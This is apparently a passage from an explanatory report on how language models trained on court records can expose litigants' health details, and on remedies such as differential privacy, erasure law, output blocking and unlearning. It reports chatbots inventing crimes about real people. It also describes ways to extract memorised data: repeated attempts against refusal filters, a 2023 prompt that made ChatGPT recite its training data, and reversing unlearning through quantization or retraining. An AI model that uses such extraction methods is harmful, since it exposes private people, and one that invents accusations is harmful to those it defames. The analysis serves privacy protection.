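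The objection about unprotected pretraining data seems right for court records. A legal assistant built on a model trained on The Pile, which includes court opinions, could fully protect the privacy of a firm's clients and still reveal Venn's epilepsy. Private fine-tuning wouldn't remove what the model had already learned. Ramesh and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on a model's knowledge from pretraining, which helps keep the model useful but is bad for anyone whose information it had memorised. The privacy guarantee also doesn't hold for any fine-tuning text that was already in the pretraining data.

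Tramèr and colleagues suggest pretraining on carefully selected sources, such as Wikipedia, or on text whose owners have agreed to its use. A developer of legal software could choose a base model trained without judgments, or on judgments with the litigants' names removed, if the model's maker disclosed enough about the training data to check.

### Private classification of radiology reports

Medical researchers have had more success with a narrower task. In *Learning to Diagnose Privately*, Bhattacharjee, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained small models to read chest X-ray reports and choose from 14 labels, such as pneumonia or fracture. They used 20,883 training reports and merged each patient's reports into a single record.

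They used LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of additional parameters instead of changing all of a model's existing ones. This suits differential privacy because fewer parameters need noise. They scored the models with a weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label and gives more weight to common labels.

| Training method | Best F1 score |
|---|---|
| LoRA with differential privacy, epsilon 10 | 0.89 |
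| LoRA without differential privacy | 0.90 |
| All parameters, without differential privacy | 0.96 |

Differential privacy lowered the score by about one point, while LoRA, the method that made private training practical, lowered it by about six. On a second collection, of CT scan reports, LoRA without differential privacy scored 0.79 and full training scored 0.97.

The privacy was also weaker than these scores suggest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues class an epsilon of 10 as weak at one point in the paper, and it allows the odds to change by a factor of 22,000. Their formula for the noise depends only on epsilon, but the total privacy loss also depends on delta and the number of training steps, so the real epsilon may be higher than stated. Another language model supplied the labels, so the scores measure agreement with that model rather than with doctors.

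A classifier also reveals much less than a chatbot because it outputs labels instead of sentences. A workers' compensation board could use the same approach to sort claims by type of injury, with each worker's file as one record, and wouldn't need a model that can write about the workers.

### Whether the method suits court records

Differential privacy gives the strongest guarantee to litigants who appear in only one or two training sequences, probably most of them. Those people already face little risk from a general-purpose model. The guarantee matters more in fine-tuning, where training with an epsilon of 8 sharply reduced the leakage of names from European Court of Human Rights cases.

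Differential privacy gives the least protection to people whose cases went to appeal, made the news or became precedents. Deduplication helps somewhat. If each document counts as one sequence, removing the reprint from the five documents that mention Venn's epilepsy reduces the limit on the odds from about 22,000 to about 3,000 at an epsilon of 2. Grouping the remaining documents by case number would do more, since only the later case that quotes her judge would stay separate.

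Training with differential privacy would make a model less useful to lawyers. The model would probably still learn a ruling that hundreds of later judgments discuss, but not an obscure one, and it might make up a ruling in its place. This would be less of a problem for a legal assistant with a search tool.

Differentially private training suits confidential files much better than published judgments. A compensation tribunal that needed more than its published, anonymised decisions could fine-tune a model on its original files, treating each worker's whole file as one record. Judges, doctors and employers would appear in many files, but each worker's medical history would mostly appear only in that worker's file. The tribunal would still need a base model that had not already learned about the same workers from court appeals or news stories.

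## Complaints, erasure requests and removal from a finished model

Deduplication, scrubbing and differential privacy all have to happen before or during training. Someone whose details turn up in a finished model's answers can only complain, sue or ask the developer to remove those details. Most of the complaints described below concern false statements. The closest precedent for court records is older than ChatGPT and involved an ordinary website.

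### Globe24h

In 2013, a Romanian website called Globe24h.com began copying Canadian court and tribunal decisions in bulk. The decisions were already free to read on sites such as CanLII, a Canadian legal database, but CanLII and most courts stop search engines from listing individual decisions. Globe24h did not, so a search for someone's name could bring up details of their divorce, bankruptcy or illness.

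The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Website that generates revenue by republishing Canadian court decisions* (2015) covers complaints from 27 people, about a third of them over family cases such as divorce and custody. One man ran a business under his own name, and searches for the business turned up medical and financial details from a legal dispute. Some complainants accepted that courts have to publish decisions and objected only to people finding the decisions through a casual search. The website, Globe24h, charged for fast removal, at first €19 per document and later as much as €200. Some people paid and then found another decision about themselves on the site.

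One complainant, known as A.T., took the case to court and won. According to the Federal Court's *A.T. v. Globe24h.com* (2017), the commissioner had by then received 49 complaints and CanLII more than 150. One complaint concerned an immigration case that disclosed a woman's HIV infection. Canadian law lets a business use personal information from court records without consent only if the use relates directly to the reason the information is in the record. The judge held that Globe24h's use did not, ordered the site to remove the decisions and awarded A.T. C$5,000. According to Brown's *Globe24h PIPEDA ruling should be no surprise*, the site appeared to be offline about a month later.

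The Globe24h case is good evidence that making court text searchable by name can hurt people even when none of it was secret. It is weaker evidence of how a court would treat an AI developer, because the removal fees counted heavily against Globe24h and its operator did not take part in the hearing. A developer of a legal research tool could also argue that its use is much closer to the reason courts publish decisions.

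The operator made one good point to the investigators, that courts wanting privacy should anonymise decisions before publishing them, as Romanian courts do. Changes made after publication may not reach existing copies. In January 2014, CanLII told Globe24h that a court had ordered anonymity for the parties in one decision, but Globe24h still had the original version on its site in May 2016. A model that had memorised that version would likewise retain the parties' names after the order.

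### Complaints about chatbots

In March 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man who had asked ChatGPT who he was. According to noyb (2025), ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. It added that the case had highlighted "issues of mental health". The man has never faced a criminal charge. The answer correctly gave his home town and number of sons, and the age gap between the two boys in the story was close to the real one.

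This shows that a chatbot can attach an invented crime to a real private person, but not that the correct details came from training data. His home town, Trondheim, is one of Norway's largest cities, and the complaint rests on one conversation. Asking ChatGPT the same question about other Norwegian names would have shown how often it placed people in Trondheim with three sons. The complaint was still pending in November 2026, according to noyb, and the Irish regulator is now leading the case.

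A German case is closer to court records. Microsoft's Copilot described a journalist who had covered trials in Tübingen for decades as a defendant who had confessed to child abuse. It also gave out his address and phone number, according to heise's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*. The journalist suspects that Copilot combined his name with the crimes he had reported on. The address may have come from a live web search, so it isn't evidence of memorisation. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*, prosecutors declined to bring charges, and Microsoft could delete the false claims only temporarily. Ibrahim's (2026) *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* treats the case as a sign of gaps in liability and oversight.

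### Why a true leak would be hard to prove

Neither chatbot complaint involved a litigant's true diagnosis. This is only weak evidence that such leaks don't happen, because several things would hide them.

If a chatbot revealed the epilepsy of Orla Venn, the fictional bus driver, she might never find out. The people on Globe24h could search their own names and see what an employer would see, but a chatbot's answer appears only to the person who asked, and the next person may get a different one. The Norwegian man and the German journalist both discovered the false stories about them by looking themselves up.

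She would also have less reason to complain to a regulator about inaccuracy, since the answer would be correct. A complaint could spread the information further. A.T. had to ask the court to replace his name with initials to keep the ruling from exposing him again.

If she did complain, she would have to show that the diagnosis came from training and not from a guess, her own prompt or a web search. She would need a saved transcript with search switched off, answers to the same question about comparable people, and the developer's confirmation that the model was trained on the judgment. By the time anyone investigated, the model might no longer be available. When noyb filed its complaint, ChatGPT had already gained web search and no longer repeated the murder story.

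### The Canadian investigation of ChatGPT

Even regulators can struggle to get this evidence. Canada's federal privacy commissioner and those of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta spent three years investigating GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind early versions of ChatGPT. They concluded in *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026) that the training data "necessarily included" sensitive details such as medical information. They inferred this from the size of the data and the lack of filters, because OpenAI refused to let them examine its systems. They did not measure how much medical information the data contained or how much of it the models had retained.

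The regulators' reasoning resembles that of the Globe24h ruling. Information that anyone can open on a website is "publicly accessible", but Canadian privacy law exempts only a narrower class of "publicly available" information from consent requirements. The regulators found that text scraped for training would generally fall outside this exemption, partly because training is unrelated to the reason people posted the text. The same reasoning seems to apply to court judgments used to train a general chatbot, though less clearly to those used for a legal research tool.

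OpenAI told the regulators that it now masks names and other identifying details of private individuals before training. On a public benchmark, after some training on similar examples, the masking tool found 98 to 99 percent of personal details and wrongly flagged 3 to 6 percent. If it worked as well on judgments, it would separate most litigants from their diagnoses, but court text is harder for such tools than the material they usually process. It would also have to classify Venn as a private person even though a court had published her name.

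The federal commissioner conditionally accepted the tool and other promised changes as a solution, but regulators in British Columbia and Alberta considered the complaint about consent unresolved under their own laws.

### Whether a model contains personal data

European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances. Whether Venn could use this right against a model depends partly on whether the model itself contains her data.

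Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that a language model doesn't store personal data. In its view, the model holds fragments of words and the mathematical relations between them, but no record of any person. The authority said people can exercise their rights over the system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model's parameters.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different position in its opinion 28/2024 that December. It held that regulators have to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model qualifies only if the chance of extracting that data, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant, considering every method that someone is reasonably likely to use.

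*LLMs Are Not Databases* (2026), an issue brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, a US research centre, broadly sides with Hamburg, although it deals with American law. It argues that memorisation is rare, mostly affects repeated or predictable text, and matters legally only when a model discloses something. It also warns that treating parameters as stored records would discourage useful technology.

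| Position | Does the model contain personal data? | What Venn could demand |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg authority | No | Action on answers about her, but not on the parameters |
| European Data Protection Board | It depends on how easily someone could extract it | Possibly erasure from the model itself |
| ICLE, on US law | No | Whatever the law provides against a disclosure |

The Board's test fits the evidence best. A model fine-tuned on European Court of Human Rights cases, from which attackers recovered 23 percent of the names, would clearly fail it. A general-purpose model that had trained once on Venn's judgment might well pass with respect to her information. Hamburg's description of how models work is accurate, but someone could extract a diagnosis even if the model doesn't store it as a separate record.

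ICLE's claim that verbatim copying is rare also rests partly on a misleading figure. It says researchers confirmed 604 copied passages among 600,000 GPT-2 samples, or about 0.1 percent. But the researchers checked only 1,800 of those samples, so the true rate could be higher. Other studies do support the view that verbatim copying is a small share of output. ICLE concedes that a model can expose someone without copying any text verbatim.

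A Munich court considered a similar question in copyright law in November 2025. It held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that this in itself amounted to copying them. The lyrics were widely repeated online, so the ruling is little guide to whether a model would memorise an obscure judgment, but it undermines the argument that parameters can never contain a work. In the UK, the law firm note *When AI forgets to forget* (CMS, 2026) takes a position close to the Board's. It says that training and using a model counts as processing personal data if someone can reasonably identify individuals from the model or its output.

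### Health details in court text under European law

Article 9 of the GDPR gives health data extra protection by prohibiting its use unless an exception applies. One exception covers courts doing judicial work, which protects the judge who wrote about Venn's epilepsy but not a company that later trains on the judgment. Another covers information the person has clearly made public, but Venn didn't publish her diagnosis, so that exception probably doesn't help the company either.

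German judgments leave out litigants' names, which mostly avoids the problem. The European Court of Human Rights publishes names, and its cases often describe injuries and illnesses, so a developer that trains on them has more to justify.

Developers can point to a 2019 ruling by the EU's highest court on search engines. The court accepted that a search engine can't check every page in advance, and held that the prohibition applies only when someone asks the search engine to remove a link. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but deleting a fact from a model is harder than deleting a link.

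### Remedies in the United States

American litigants have very little legal protection when someone accurately repeats a public court record. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that a state could not make a broadcaster pay damages for accurately reporting a rape victim's name from court records open to the public. People can sue over the publication of private facts, but a diagnosis in a published judgment is unlikely to count as private. California's privacy law excludes public records, and HIPAA doesn't cover a developer merely because its training data included medical text.

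Two other laws depend on how someone uses the information. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers companies that assemble reports on people for purposes such as hiring. ICLE explains that the Act could apply if a company used a language model to produce such reports, which would then have to meet rules on accuracy and permitted use. The Act probably wouldn't cover a chatbot's developer just because an employer typed Venn's name into the chatbot. If the employer then turned her down because of her epilepsy, she might have a claim for disability discrimination, but she would have to find out why she was turned down.

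US law therefore gives Venn a better claim if the chatbot gets her illness wrong, because she could sue for defamation, though such a case is hard to win. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a case brought by a radio host. ChatGPT had told a journalist that a real lawsuit accused the host of embezzlement, when the lawsuit had nothing to do with him. The court noted that ChatGPT had warned users about errors and that the journalist hadn't believed the answer, but an employer might be less careful.

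### Blocking an answer

Developers can stop a finished model from giving an answer without changing what it has memorised. They can train the model to refuse certain questions, or use separate software to check prompts and answers for a particular name. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI responded to an earlier complaint about a public figure's date of birth by saying it could block data on certain prompts but could not correct it. noyb objects that blocking hides the data from users while the company keeps processing it.

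For Venn, a block would probably stop most casual questions, which may be the greatest threat she faces. But a filter that looks for her name would miss a question about "the bus driver who sued over a fall", and it might block answers about other people called Orla Venn. To filter out her diagnosis, the company would have to list her as having epilepsy. Anyone running a downloaded model can leave the filter out.

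OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that, in an internal test, GPT-3.5 blocked private or sensitive information 98 percent of the time and GPT-4 100 percent. It didn't provide evidence for these figures. The categories it tried to block were also narrower than the law's definition of personal information, and it had no measure for opinions or rumours about people. Even a 98 percent rate leaves room for a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 2 percent chance of getting through, 100 attempts would have an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once:

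1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Repeated attempts are rarely independent, so the real figure could be much lower. But in 2023 an unusual prompt made ChatGPT recite its training data, which showed that refusals can fail all at once for text that had seemed well hidden.

### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to change the model itself. The developer trains the finished model further, this time to make some text less probable. A simple version uses two sets of text. One contains what the model should forget, such as Venn's judgment and every copy of it, and the other contains similar text that it should keep. Training then minimises:

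(penalty on the text to keep) − λ × (penalty on the text to forget)

The penalty is the one used in ordinary training. The minus sign reverses its effect for the text to forget, so the model learns to give "epilepsy" a lower probability after Venn's name. The number λ controls the strength of this reversed penalty. If λ is too high, the model also gets worse at ordinary legal text, and if it is too low, the diagnosis remains in the model.

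Ideally, the model would behave as if it had never trained on the judgment. If the developer suppresses the diagnosis further, so that the model will suggest any illness for Venn except epilepsy, a careful attacker could notice the gap and infer the diagnosis. The developer also has to find every text that mentions the diagnosis, including the appeal judgment and later cases that quote the trial judge.

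Tests suggest that unlearning often hides information without removing it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied several unlearning methods to models that had learned news articles and books. Methods designed to preserve the model's general abilities left an average of 21 percent of the targeted knowledge in place. That share rose to 83 percent after the researchers rounded the parameters to 4 bits each, a routine way to make a model smaller, because unlearning had changed the parameters so slightly that rounding undid much of the change.

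Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used a stricter test. They had models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and then asked about the others, which could not be inferred from the first group. This restored 88 percent of the original accuracy on facts learned in pretraining. If the same held for court records, someone with a copy of the model could retrain it on a few other litigants' diagnoses and recover Venn's. Their results also suggest that facts learned in later fine-tuning are easier to remove for good, which would help a tribunal that fine-tuned a model on its own files.

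Both tests assume access to the parameters, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have. Neither covered diagnoses from court records. In the experiment on German discharge summaries, which did involve patients' names, unlearning reduced the number of correct answers in one attack but didn't change the number of different names exposed.

The only sure way to remove text from a model is to train a new one without it. This is what happened in Canada, where OpenAI told the regulators that it had retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and had used its masking tool throughout the training of their replacements. People can also ask OpenAI to filter their details out of future training, provided it can tell that the information is about them. If Venn asked, she would be protected from the next model onwards and would rely on output blocking until then.

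Even publishing a cleaner version of a model that anyone can download doesn't solve the problem, because the developer can't retrieve the copies people already have.
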